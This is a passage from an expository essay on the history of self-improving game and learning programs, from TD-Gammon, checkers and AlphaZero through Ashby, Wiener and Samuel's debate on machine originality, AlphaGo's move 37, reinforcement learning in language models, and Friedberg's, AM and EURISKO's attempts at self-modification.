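*Y*ₜ is the estimate at move *t*, and α is a small number that limits the size of each correction. The *g* terms measure how much an estimate would change if each weight changed slightly. This solves the problem of the hidden units, because it shows how much each of their weights contributed to the estimate. The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how far back the credit goes. If λ is 0.5 and the estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.60, the rule applies the full difference of 0.10 to the estimate of 0.50, half of it to the estimate before that, and a quarter to the one before that.

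This is called temporal difference learning. It resembles Samuel's comparison of scores at successive turns, but it calculates how to distribute the credit, whereas Samuel only matched plus and minus signs. At the end of a game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. This ties the estimates to winning, so Tesauro didn't need a fixed term for piece advantage.

The network began by playing at random, so a game could take several hundred or even several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 when people play. Within a few thousand games, it had learned to hit exposed checkers and to avoid exposing its own. Subtler judgements, such as when a particular point on the board stops being useful, came after tens of thousands. The best of these networks had 40 hidden units and, after 200,000 games, was about as good as Neurogammon, without expert games or hand-made features. Tesauro inspected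 its weights and found orderly patterns that corresponded roughly to features a programmer might have designed. He linked this result to Samuel's goal of having a program discover its own features.

Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-made features to TD-Gammon's input, and the program improved greatly. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players, or about a quarter of a point per game. Version 2.0 lost 7 points in 38 games, and version 2.1 lost a single point in 40 games against the former world champion Bill Robertie. The later versions also had more training and looked further ahead, so the features don't explain all of the progress. Still, TD-Gammon had only matched a good intermediate program with learned features alone, and it approached the best human players after Tesauro added the hand-made ones.

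TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played certain opening rolls by moving a checker to a valuable point where the opponent could easily hit it. TD-Gammon rated separating the two rearmost checkers higher. After Robertie published the analysis, top players tried this move, and almost everyone adopted it.

Backgammon may have made this unusually easy. Tesauro pointed out that the dice force a program to explore varied positions, and that a small change in a position usually changes the chance of winning only a little. Pollack and Blair, in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, give good reason to think the game mattered as much as the learning rule. They used simple hill-climbing instead of temporal differences, on a network whose 4,000 parameters all started at zero, and still got a competitive player. Baxter, Tridgell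 and Weaver noted that several attempts to repeat TD-Gammon's success in Othello, Go and chess had been disappointing.

### Back to checkers

Chellapilla and Fogel, in *Evolving an Expert Checkers Playing Program without Using Human Expertise*, tried the idea on Samuel's game, which has no dice. Their player, later known as Blondie24, used a network that received 32 numbers, one for each playing square, positive for its own pieces and negative for the opponent's. It also received their sum, which is the difference in pieces. The network had 5,046 weights, and the value of a king was also adjustable.

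They set these numbers by imitating evolution. They started with 15 random networks and made one offspring from each by adding a random amount to every weight. All 30 then played checkers, earning 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −2 for a loss, and the 15 with the highest totals survived. Selection used only these totals, so the procedure didn't assign credit to any particular game, move or weight. Each weight also had its own typical step size for the random changes. These step sizes changed from parent to offspring too, so a small part of the learning procedure was itself evolving.

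After 840 generations, which took six months and 126,000 games, Chellapilla and Fogel used the best network to play 165 games against people on a gaming website. The network earned a rating of about 2,046, which placed it in the expert class, one below master, and ahead of more than 99% of the site's rated players.

To test whether the network had learned anything beyond counting pieces, Chellapilla and Fogel played it against a program that did only that, in two series of 14 games. Such a program can beat many people if it looks far enough ahead. When both looked equally far ahead, the network won 10 games, drew 3 and lost 1. When both had equal time, the piece counter usually searched at least two ply deeper, and the network won 8, drew 4 and lost 2. Another checkers program had to finish most of these games to decide the winner, and a result as lopsided as 8 to 2 would occur by chance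 about one time in nine. The series at equal depth is stronger evidence that the network had found useful properties of a position, though Chellapilla and Fogel could not say what those properties were.

"Without using human expertise" is a slight overstatement. The first hidden layer had 91 units, one for each square block of the board from 3×3 up to the whole 8×8, and this layout built in the knowledge that neighbouring squares belong together. The look-ahead search also scored every won position 1 and every lost one −1, so the program had the goal built in whenever the end of the game was within reach. Chellapilla and Fogel nonetheless compare the network to a person who has to play without being told the object of the game. They did leave more open than Samuel, because their evolving networks had to learn that having more pieces is good, a rule he had fixed in advance.

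The evolved player was still far weaker than the best checkers program, Chinook, which had a rating of 2,814. Chinook's developers had chosen its features and tuned their weights by hand. In an HPCwire (2000) report on the evolved player, Jonathan Schaeffer described Chinook as infused with human expertise from the beginning.

A year later, he helped test whether that handwork was necessary. Developers of game programs had doubted that learned weights could compete with the best hand-tuned ones, and Chinook's had taken five years to tune. In *Temporal Difference Learning Applied to a High-Performance Game-Playing Program*, Schaeffer, Hlynka and Jussila (2001) reported that weights set by temporal difference learning could compete with Chinook's hand-tuned weights. This was close to a retest of Samuel's method at championship level. Given good features, a program could set their weights about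 as well as specialists could. Finding such features was a separate problem, and the evolved networks had not come near Chinook's level of play.

### Only the rules

AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind announced in 2017, closed that gap in chess, shogi and Go. Its developers gave it the rules of each game and the positions of the pieces, but no human games, piece values or list of features. A large network with random starting weights estimated who would win and which moves looked promising. AlphaZero then played games against itself, using a look-ahead search based on those estimates to choose its moves. Training adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the final result, much as Samuel's program had used its look-ahead scores as targets.

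AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, a leading program whose developers had refined its evaluation function by hand for years.

In 1959 Samuel suggested that a program might generate features from theories proposed by people who studied the game. AlphaZero learned its features without such theories, by adjusting millions of weights to reduce an error. Samuel's program had adjusted its 16 weights in much the same way. So finding good features doesn't require human insight, at least in board games, where a program can play any number of games and the rules determine who won.

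People still did much of the work, but at a more general level. They designed the network and the search, wrote the rules into the program and decided what the training should reward. They didn't need to know what a good chess position looks like for any of this, and the same learning procedure worked for three games.

### Can a program find the learning procedure too?

Samuel remarked in a footnote to his 1967 paper that improving the program's search involved learning by people. He wrote that it would be nice to give that task to the computer, but that nobody had found a practical way to do it.

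*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent attempt, a system that redesigns optimisers. Optimisers are programs that search for the numbers that make a formula's value as small or as large as possible. A loop that adjusts one checkers weight in steps of 0.1 is a very simple optimiser. Researchers already train neural networks to control an optimiser's choices while it runs, for instance by changing the size of its steps. But people choose the optimiser, the information the network receives and the training method.

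Yu and colleagues gave those decisions to two agents based on the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One agent edits the code of the optimiser and of the network that controls it. The other edits the instructions that both agents follow, including its own. After each round, the system trains the new version and measures how much of the gap between the starting value and the best possible value the optimiser closes. An optimiser that gets from 100 to 20 on a problem whose lowest possible value is 0 scores 0.8. The system ran for 100 rounds, starting from a deliberately naive design.

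They report that the resulting optimisers beat the best existing human-designed ones on three types of problem, with a "performance leap" of 121.7%, 114.7% and 104.3%. These figures may be ratios of the new scores to the old, in which case the gains are about 22%, 15% and 4%. If they are percentage increases, the scores more than doubled, and because a perfect score is 1, the existing methods must have scored below 0.5. The search also used test problems to compare candidates, and if the final evaluation used the same ones, it probably favours the winner.

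Even by the smaller figures, the agents found a better learning procedure than the one they started with, a step Samuel had no way to automate. But the agents relied on language models, which learn from human-written text and code, very likely including many published optimisers. Yu and colleagues also chose the problems, the scoring formula and the rule for selecting which earlier version to edit next.

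## Can a program outplay its designer without imagination?

Samuel's program learned to beat him, although he could give it no better judgement of checkers than his own. The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby had argued in 1952 that this could happen, three years before Samuel finished the first version that learned. Ashby discussed the question in a talk to a conference on cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines) and in a paper titled "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?"

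Many people assumed that a program without imagination could not outplay its designer. One traditional argument for the existence of God relies on the premise that a made thing cannot show more design than its maker put into it. A chess machine that beat its maker would be a counterexample to that premise.

### Ashby's argument

Ashby's case that the machine can win comes down to six steps:

1. A random source, such as a noisy vacuum tube, produces moves that the designer would never have proposed.
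2. The designer can build a test that recognises a good result, such as a won game, without knowing which moves lead to it.
3. The machine can play, apply the test, and keep whatever led to good results.
4. The moves it keeps therefore depend on the results of play, and not on the designer's opinion of those moves.
5. Given enough games, the results can pick out better moves than the designer could.
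6. So the machine can come to outplay its designer.

If imagination means thinking up a promising move before any test has supported it, none of these steps requires imagination. The random source generates moves without regard to their quality, and the test only compares results.

Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, extended the argument to all kinds of problems. He thought people admire the wrong thing in a genius, because "nothing is easier than the generation of new ideas". A child who doodles symbols will sometimes write a correct equation. Ashby's example equation has 13 symbols, each chosen from about 50, so it is one of 50¹³ possible strings, or roughly 2⁷³. He calculated that molecular collisions in a cubic centimetre of air, read in a suitable code, produce this equation more than 100,000 times a second. A mathematician differs from both the child and the air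 by rejecting the other strings.

Ashby then answered the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. He measured selection in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Suppose he needs a plumber, knows only Brown and Green, and chooses Green. That is a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, which is a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. Both selected the same plumber, but the secretary selected from a much larger set. Similarly, a designer who specifies "win the game" makes a small selection, and the machine makes a much larger one when it finds moves that win.

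The analogy makes the machine's task look a little easier than it is. The secretary's directory is in alphabetical order, but a machine with only a random source and a test has to try the numbers one by one. This makes "given enough games" the weakest part of the argument, and Ashby spent half of his 1956 paper on it. If a problem has 1,000 components with 100 options each, and only the complete combination can pass the test, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, too many for any machine to try. If the machine can test each component separately, it needs at most 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 tests, which would take little more than a day at one per second.

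Most real problems lie between these extremes. Ashby thought chess was an unusually bad case, because moving a rook one square can abruptly change a position's value. Samuel's program had an easier search than the machine in the argument, because it varied the weights of a formula rather than the moves themselves, and good weights tend to lie near other good weights. Ashby's six steps show that a machine can outplay its designer, but how long this takes depends on the problem and on how the designer set up the search.

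### Where the extra skill comes from

In the discussion of Ashby's talk, the engineer Julian Bigelow objected that a random source adds no information. If he was right, it is hard to see how such a source could make a machine better than its designer.

Bigelow was right about the random source on its own. Suppose there are 1,024 plans against an opponent, and exactly one of them wins. Before any game, each plan has one chance in 1,024 of being the winner, and a noisy tube that picks plan 617 doesn't change that plan's chance. Identifying the winner takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information, and the tube supplies none of them.

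The machine gets its information from playing. If plan 617 loses, the result eliminates one plan out of 1,024, which provides about 0.0014 bits. If it wins, the result provides all ten bits. Testing the plans one at a time takes about 512 games on average. If each test could eliminate half of the remaining plans, ten would be enough. Ten is the base-2 logarithm of 1,024, and Ashby gave this logarithm as the lower limit for any such search.

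If the machine ignores its results, it can pick plans at random forever without improving. But it doesn't need randomness, because it can try the plans in order and find the winner about as quickly. Ashby's own machine, the Homeostat, had four interacting units that changed their settings until the whole system was stable. Its "random" variation came from a table of about 300,000 combinations fixed in advance. Samuel's rule for correcting weights had no random element either. So the machine needs variation that includes good options the designer would have overlooked, but that variation doesn't have to be random.

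The editor's introduction to a later reprint of Ashby's papers similarly concludes that the true designer of such a machine is the combination of its builder and its environment, which adds to the original design by sending the machine information.

Self-play complicates this answer because the program has no outside opponent. Every result follows from the rules of the game and the program's code, including any numbers it uses to vary its play. A person with unlimited time could work out all the games from the code before the program played any of them, so in that sense the environment adds nothing. But the person who wrote the code doesn't know how the games will turn out, and the program gets that information by playing them. Whether skill was "in" the program from the start therefore depends on whether "in" means that the code implied it or that somebody knew it. The best-known argument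 about Samuel's program depended partly on the same ambiguity.

### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, discussed learning machines in a December 1959 lecture, and *Science* published a version in May 1960. In that paper, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this can make them both effective and dangerous.

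Wiener's main evidence was IBM's checkers program, which he reported was markedly better than its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. (Samuel's own figure was 8 or 10 hours.) Wiener granted that the program could consider only a rigid list of factors, but he held that it showed originality in its tactics, which could be quite unforeseen, and even in how it weighted its strategy. He described the learning only loosely, as a machine stopping between games to look for weights that fit its wins better than its losses, whereas Samuel's program made most of its corrections during games.

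Wiener's more interesting point was that a machine can escape its designer's control by being faster, without being more intelligent. He allowed that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but a machine can finish a task long before anyone understands how it is doing it. In one of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output fills up with unsaleable bottles and bankrupts its owner before he learns that he should have stopped it. In another, a machine for fighting wars learns from a war game whose scoring doesn't match what the country wants, and it wins by that scoring but the country doesn't survive.

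Samuel replied in *Science* that September with what he called a refutation. According to the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by following the programmer's rules. Samuel agreed with Wiener about much of what machines might do. He expected programs that would modify these rules, programs that would modify how they modified them, and machines that would design better machines. But he insisted that a machine could do none of this until someone had told it how to proceed.

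Samuel's own experiment contradicts his claim that "nothing comes out" if he meant results, because he didn't know the final weights and so couldn't have put them in. The experiment does support the claim if he meant purposes, since the fixed piece-advantage term determined whether Alpha learned ordinary or give-away checkers, and Alpha could not change that aim.

Each man was therefore right about a different claim. The program produced results nobody had foreseen, as Wiener pointed out, but this doesn't show that it had a purpose of its own. Samuel's argument that it had no such purpose doesn't make Wiener's machines safe, because the bottle factory and the war machine can cause a disaster without a will, by doing exactly what people told them to do.

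Samuel and Wiener may have disagreed less than either thought. In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" in his later years. Yet he endorsed the earlier paper's view that the dangers of machines come from "our own stupidities and shortcomings", not from an independent will. A factory that makes bottles nobody wants because somebody gave it the wrong target fits this description.

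Wiener returned to Samuel's program in *God and Golem, Inc* in 1963 and wrote more carefully that it "learns, or at least appears to learn". He defined learning as adjusting the way a system turns inputs into outputs so that its performance improves by some criterion of merit. This definition doesn't require the system to choose the criterion, so Samuel could have accepted it. Wiener also put Ashby's question in religious terms. In the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, God contends with the Devil, whom he created, and Wiener asked whether any creator can play a significant game against his own creature. An omniscient creator can't, since he would already know the perfect move in every position, but a limited one can, and may lose. Samuel was limited in this sense because he knew the rules of checkers but could not work out everything they implied.

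### Samuel's argument about the will

Douglas Hofstadter discussed Samuel's reply in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about minds, machines and systems that refer to themselves. He read it as an argument from infinite regress. According to this argument, a machine needs instructions to act, further instructions to change those instructions, and so on. A person has supplied the last set wherever the series stops, so the machine never has a will entirely its own.

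Hofstadter compared this with a puzzle by Lewis Carroll. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a conclusion that follows from two premises. The Tortoise accepts the premises but asks for a rule stating that if they are true, the conclusion is true. When Achilles adds the rule, the Tortoise asks for another rule that permits him to apply it, and so on forever. If the Tortoise were right, nobody could draw a conclusion. People do draw conclusions, because at some point a brain carries out the step without consulting another rule.

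Nobody designed their own brain or chose all of their desires from the beginning, so if having a will required that, people would have no wills either. Hofstadter concluded that Samuel's argument fails to distinguish people from machines.

Samuel anticipated this difficulty. He wrote that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Hofstadter rejected this choice, arguing that people are mechanical and still have wills, because a will can arise from the way a physical system is organised. This is a good reply to the claim that a programmed machine could never have a will. But it gives no reason to think that any existing program has one, and a program that adjusts 16 weights to match its look-ahead scores is a poor candidate.

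### Lovelace's note and Turing's answer

In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace took a position similar to Samuel's in her published notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions "to originate anything" and could do whatever we know how to order it to perform.

The second half of Lovelace's remark doesn't rule out unexpected results. A learning program does what its author knows how to order, but it can still produce something the author didn't know, as Samuel's did. Lovelace herself didn't think a machine's output had to be familiar, and elsewhere in the notes she suggested that the engine might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between the notes in a form it could work on.

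In 1950, Turing restated Lovelace's remark as the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated too hastily what they would do. He blamed the objection on the assumption that a person who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. The same false assumption makes self-play look incapable of producing anything new.

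But surprise is a weak test of originality. *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality* (Delacroix, 2021) points out that Lovelace never mentioned surprise. A painter can break every accepted norm without surprising anyone, and someone can surprise a whole audience by following instructions to the letter. A mother who can't predict what her toddler will do next doesn't necessarily call the child original. Turing's surprise at his own arithmetic mistakes was a trivial kind, caused by the limits of human memory and calculation.

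Turing offered a stronger standard in a 1951 radio broadcast, which Delacroix also discusses. If a program led a machine to do "something interesting which we had not anticipated", he was inclined to say that the machine had originated it. The word "interesting" excludes most of the toddler's behaviour and the arithmetic mistakes. Samuel's weights probably meet the standard, since the program that used them beat him.

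Delacroix herself sets a stricter standard, with two conditions. First, she says that to originate something is to produce work that has a future because other people take it up. TD-Gammon did well on this condition, since leading backgammon players adopted its openings. Second, she requires creative autonomy, a term she takes from Boden for the ability to question and change given rules or conventions. In her view, a pupil who has mastered long division and a computer that plays chess both have only operational autonomy. She concludes that Lovelace was right, since present machines lack the interpretive abilities that underlie an effort to originate something.

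That conclusion is compatible with Ashby's. Delacroix asks what drives an agent to seek something original, while Ashby asked only whether the machine could win. A program with no drive to be original can still find moves its designer would have missed.

### Move 37

The best-known example of such a move comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 × 19 lines and try to surround territory. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo, a forerunner of AlphaZero, won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Strong players rarely did this so early, because it lets the opponent build secure territory between the stone and the edge. Some commentators at first suspected a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to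 reply and later lost the game.

AlphaGo found the move with two neural networks and a look-ahead search. One network had learned from a large collection of games between strong human players, and it estimated how likely each move was. The other estimated who would win from a given position. In simplified form, the search gave each possible move a priority for further examination:

priority = *Q* + *cP*/(1 + *N*)

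*Q* is the average estimated result of the positions the search has examined after that move. *P* is the probability from the first network, *N* is the number of times the search has tried the move, and *c* is a constant. The second term shrinks as the search tries a move more often.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *c* is 1 and the search has tried two moves 99 times each. A conventional move has *P* = 0.4 and an average result of 0.52, so its priority is 0.52 + 0.4/100 = 0.524. An unusual move has *P* = 0.0001 and an average result of 0.55, so its priority is just over 0.55. The human habits that AlphaGo learned from still favour the conventional move, but by now they count for almost nothing beside the results of looking ahead. (In the full formula, the second term also grows with the total number of tries, and this gives very unlikely moves a chance of being tried at all.)

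David Silver, who led the research, later found that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human player choosing move 37 at about one in 10,000. The program had no separate procedure for being original, and it played the move because its search scored it higher than the alternatives.

Looking ahead can fairly be called a kind of imagination, since the program examines positions that are not on the board. But in that sense every program that searches through moves has imagination, including Samuel's, which makes the claim that self-improvement needs imagination much less interesting.

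People also often read too much into the figure of one in 10,000. AlphaGo gave a similarly low probability to Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which it failed to foresee and which led to its only defeat. Most moves that strong players would choose once in 10,000 times are bad. Move 37 was remarkable because it was both unlikely and good, and it counted as good because it served the fixed aim of winning the game.

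AlphaGo's move was surprising, valuable and within the rules of Go, so it fits Boden's description of exploring an existing space. Whether it also transformed that space depends on how the space is defined. The rules of Go stayed the same, but AlphaGo helped to change the conventions that strong players followed, because professionals adopted several of its ideas. If creativity requires a program to choose its own aim, the move was not creative, since people decided that AlphaGo should try to win.

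### New abilities, or more frequent ones?

AlphaGo encouraged researchers to try similar training on language models, using reinforcement learning, or training by reward. A model writes many answers to a mathematics problem, an ordinary program compares each final answer with the known solution, and the training makes answers like the correct ones more probable. The base model is the model before this process, usually already trained on a lot of text.

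Scores on mathematics and programming tests rise considerably, but there is a dispute about why. The training may give the model new abilities, or it may only make the model use existing ones more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these possibilities with a measure called pass@k. A model gets *k* attempts at a problem and passes if at least one is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

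pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Averaging over many problems gives the share of them that a model can solve within *k* attempts. In an example with two problems and invented numbers, the base model solves problem A in 20% of its attempts and problem B in 1%. The trained model solves A in 90% and never solves B.

| Attempts (*k*) | Base model, average of A and B | Trained model, average of A and B |
|---|---|---|
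| 1 | 10.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 49% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model looks far better. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves A and usually solves B, while the trained model still solves only A. Training has made the model more reliable but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in tests of mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when *k* was small, but the base models overtook them as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at *k* = 128. Another trained model started nearly 30% ahead of its base model but fell behind as *k* rose.

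A model with hundreds of attempts might guess a number correctly after faulty reasoning, so the researchers also read the answers to some of the hardest problems. In one set, the base model had solved 25 problems that it rarely got right, and 24 of them had at least one answer with valid reasoning. The trained model had also solved 25, with valid reasoning for 23. These samples are small, but the programming results support them, because code rarely passes a full set of tests by luck. The researchers also found that the base models already assigned a reasonable probability to the trained models' reasoning. They concluded that this kind of training had made good answers more frequent without adding new ways of reasoning.

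The training method helps explain this result, because it learns only from answers that the current model writes. If the model never writes a correct solution to a problem, it never receives a reward there, and the training has nothing to reinforce. In Ashby's terms, the model supplies the variation, and selection can keep only the variants that appear. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did extend what a model could solve, as one would expect if the new variation came from outside.

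Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied in May 2025 with *ProRL*, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, logic puzzles, science questions and instructions, and took steps to keep its answers varied. They reported that the trained model beat its base model over a wide range of *k*, and that it solved some tasks on which the base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. The gains were largest on tasks the base model had handled poorly.

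The two results can both be right. A model that already solves most kinds of problem in a test has little range left to gain and could lose some, while a model that can hardly do a task has much more to gain from long training. But "however often it tried" means a limited number of attempts. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will fail every attempt in about one in 13 runs of 256 attempts, so a string of failures can't show that an ability was entirely absent.

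More recently, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) answers yes to Yue and colleagues' question in its title, provided that training follows a curriculum, with easier material before harder material. An example shows why this could help. Suppose a problem takes four steps, and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It then solves the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts, so its chance of earning any reward in 16 attempts is about 0.16%. If it can practise each step separately, its chance of getting a given step right at least once in 16 attempts is about 81%. Ashby drew the same distinction between testing whole combinations and testing components.

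If practice then raises each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem about 66% of the time. Its pass@256 rises from about 2.5% to nearly 100%, so by this measure training has extended the range of problems it can solve. Yet the base model could already do each step some of the time, and only combining them reliably is new. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition.

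Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large number of attempts (*k*), even a program that picked words at random would write a correct solution. Their base models succeeded within about 1,000 attempts, which is far more meaningful. But this makes the boundary of a model's ability depend on how many attempts a researcher can run. Without a limit, every solution would count as "already there", as in Ashby's cubic centimetre of air.

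Ashby's bits help show how much each stage of training contributes. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If it chooses each token from 50,000 possibilities, each choice is worth about 15.6 bits, the same as the secretary's search of the directory, so picking out one exact 100-token answer takes about 1,560 bits. Even if 10¹⁰⁰ different wordings were correct, finding one of them would still take more than 1,200. A base model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is only about ten bits short. Training on human text has therefore done nearly all of the selecting, and reinforcement learning can add at most the last ten bits for that problem. Those bits matter a great deal in practice, because a model that is right once in 1,000 attempts is of little use to anyone who can't tell which attempt is right.

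The main difference from the game players is that a language model begins with a large stock of human solutions and ways of reasoning, whereas AlphaZero got its skill from its own games. The experiments by Yue and colleagues used fairly small models and the training methods of early 2025, so they do not rule out larger gains from longer or better training.

Neither kind of system needed imagination, meaning foresight about which ideas would work, to improve against a fixed metric. Each needed variation that included something better and a test that kept it, and people had already supplied most of the good variation in the language models. The results can reasonably be called creative if that means a new and valuable combination of familiar steps, or an unexpected find within given rules. Showing that a program has changed the rules of its own search takes much more than showing that it tuned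 weights or probabilities against a score.

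## Why did the early programs that rewrote their own rules stop improving?

Early programs that rewrote their own rules or code soon ran out of useful changes. When a program tunes a weight, a small change usually has a small effect, so a slight improvement shows which way to adjust the weight next. Small changes to code rarely have such predictably small effects, so one improvement rarely shows what to change next.

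Take the formula from the simple checkers example, piece advantage + 0.3 × mobility. If the program is one piece ahead but has three fewer moves than its opponent, the position scores 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Four small edits to the formula or the code around it have very different effects:

| Edit | New score | Effect on play |
|---|---|---|
| Change 0.3 to 0.31 | 0.07 | almost none |
| Change the plus sign to a minus | 1.9 | the program tries to have fewer moves than its opponent |
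| Misspell "mobility" | none | the program stops with an error |
| Change a line that the program never reaches | 0.1 | none |

After the first edit, the program can compare results and then try 0.32 or 0.29, but the other three edits give it no indication of what to try next.

### Friedberg's learning machine

In 1958 Friedberg, whose system Minsky later criticised, tried to get a computer to program itself by trial and error, so that machines could do tasks for which nobody could give them a precise method. The Harvard Crimson reported in January that he had simulated an imaginary computer, Herman, on an IBM 704, the model Samuel used. He connected Herman to a "teacher", which set a task and checked the answer, and a "learner", which revised Herman's program.

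For each of the program's 64 instructions, the learner favoured whichever candidate had most often been part of a successful program.

The tasks were tiny. In one that Minsky describes, Herman had to take two bits from memory and store a 1 in a given place if both were 1, and a 0 otherwise. Herman learned some tasks, but Friedberg told the Crimson that he was not satisfied with how it learned them. According to *Some experiments in machine learning* (1959), a conference paper on ways to speed up the learning, the machine made several hundred thousand errors before its first success, on one of the simplest tasks Friedberg could imagine.

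The paper's author also calculated that a task made of two such tasks would take several hundred thousand times as long, perhaps a million hours of computing. Suppose that a trial succeeds at one task with probability 1/300,000. If a program has to get both halves right in the same trial, and the halves are independent, the probability is

1/300,000 × 1/300,000 = 1/90,000,000,000

The machine then needs about 90 billion trials on average, 300,000 times as many as for one task. These would take about a million hours, or 114 years. If the machine could test each half separately, as with the components in Ashby's example, it would need about 600,000 trials, which would take less than seven hours at the same speed.

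This calculation treats every trial as an independent random guess, but by Minsky's estimate Friedberg's machine took about a thousand times longer than random guessing. If his estimate applies to the same task, random guessing would have succeeded about once in 300 trials on the single task and about once in 90,000 on both halves of the double task. It would then have solved the double task sooner than Friedberg's machine solved the single one.

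The mesa phenomenon helps explain how a machine that learns can do worse than one that guesses. Suppose one program in 1,000 works, and 99% of single changes don't affect a program's behaviour. A machine that draws a completely new program each time needs about 1,000 trials to find one that works. A machine that makes single changes gets a new behaviour only once in 100 trials, so it needs about 100,000.

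Credit assignment was also a problem. Suppose one successful program copies the first bit to location 7 and later combines location 7 with the second bit, while another successful program does the same with location 9. All four instructions have good records. But if the learner takes the copying instruction from the first program and the combining instruction from the second, the new program fails because it copies the bit to location 7 and then reads location 9.

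In *A Learning Machine* (1959), Friedberg, Dunham and North tried several improvements. They compared machines with and without the scoring of instructions and concluded that scoring could help. Minsky disagreed. By his account, the improved machine still did slightly worse than chance, and the improvements worked mainly by making its changes larger and more random. He wanted to see better-than-chance results before crediting the scoring. The real success came when the researchers split a problem into parts and had the machine solve them in order, a procedure that did not use the scores.

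Minsky still thought hill-climbing on programs might become feasible again with a different way of deciding which solutions count as neighbours. He also endorsed a suggestion by John McCarthy, the designer of the programming language Lisp, that a search through possible functions should include, early on, combinations of functions that had already come up.

### AM: short definitions and small changes

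In the 1970s, a program called AM did something close to what McCarthy had suggested, with far better results than Friedberg's. *AM*, Douglas Lenat's doctoral thesis at Stanford (1976), describes how the program looked for interesting concepts in elementary mathematics. It started with ideas about sets, lists and similar collections, and had 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for proposing new concepts, finding examples of them and judging which were worth pursuing.

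Each concept came with a short piece of Lisp code that tested whether something was an example of it. In English, the test for a set of sets was:

*s* is a set, and every member of *s* is a set

AM could broaden the concept "set of sets" to "list of lists" by replacing "set" with "list". It could then look for examples of the new concept and patterns among them.

Haase rebuilt part of AM and explains in *Discovery Systems* (1987) how the program reached the prime numbers. When some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another, one heuristic defined a new concept for the overlap. AM found that some numbers' sets of divisors were pairs, and looking at which numbers had them led it to the primes. For example, only 1 and 7 divide 7, whereas six numbers divide 12. Another heuristic restricted an operation to an interesting special case, so AM tried adding only primes. From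 the sums it proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians had known both ideas for centuries, but neither was among AM's starting concepts.

AM had more help than this suggests. Seven years later, Lenat wrote in *EURISKO* that AM's discovery of arithmetic meant little because he had given it the idea of a bag, a collection that can contain the same thing more than once. Bags are a natural way to represent the numbers that go into a sum. AM got from collections to numbers by replacing every element with the same symbol, T, so any list of three items became (T T T). Lenat recognised these lists as numbers and gave them that name. Haase points out that the heuristic behind this step, which AM used only once, recognised only a few simple changes to lists and could do nothing with the concept it had just produced.

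AM's progress eventually slowed. As it built new concepts out of earlier ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines of Lisp to half a page, and its changes produced useful results less often. Lenat at first attributed this to the heuristics, which stayed the same while AM moved into new areas of mathematics.

### EURISKO: heuristics that change heuristics

Lenat therefore set out to write a program that could find its own heuristics. In EURISKO, which he conceived in 1976, heuristics and mathematical concepts were both stored as records with named entries, which he called slots. A heuristic that could modify one record could modify any other, including another heuristic.

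At first the results were terrible. Each heuristic had one slot for its conditions and one for its actions, and many of these slots held more than a page of Lisp. The kinds of change that had worked on AM's short definitions ruined this longer code. Over six years Lenat divided the code among many specialised slots. For example, many rules printed something just before they finished, so he moved those commands into a new slot for final printing. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the changes began to produce useful heuristics.

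EURISKO made some of these divisions itself. While it was designing electronic devices, the slot that listed a device's parts grew to dozens and sometimes hundreds. One of its heuristics proposed splitting any slot that held about three times the average number of entries, so EURISKO replaced the parts slot with separate slots for gates, wires and other components.

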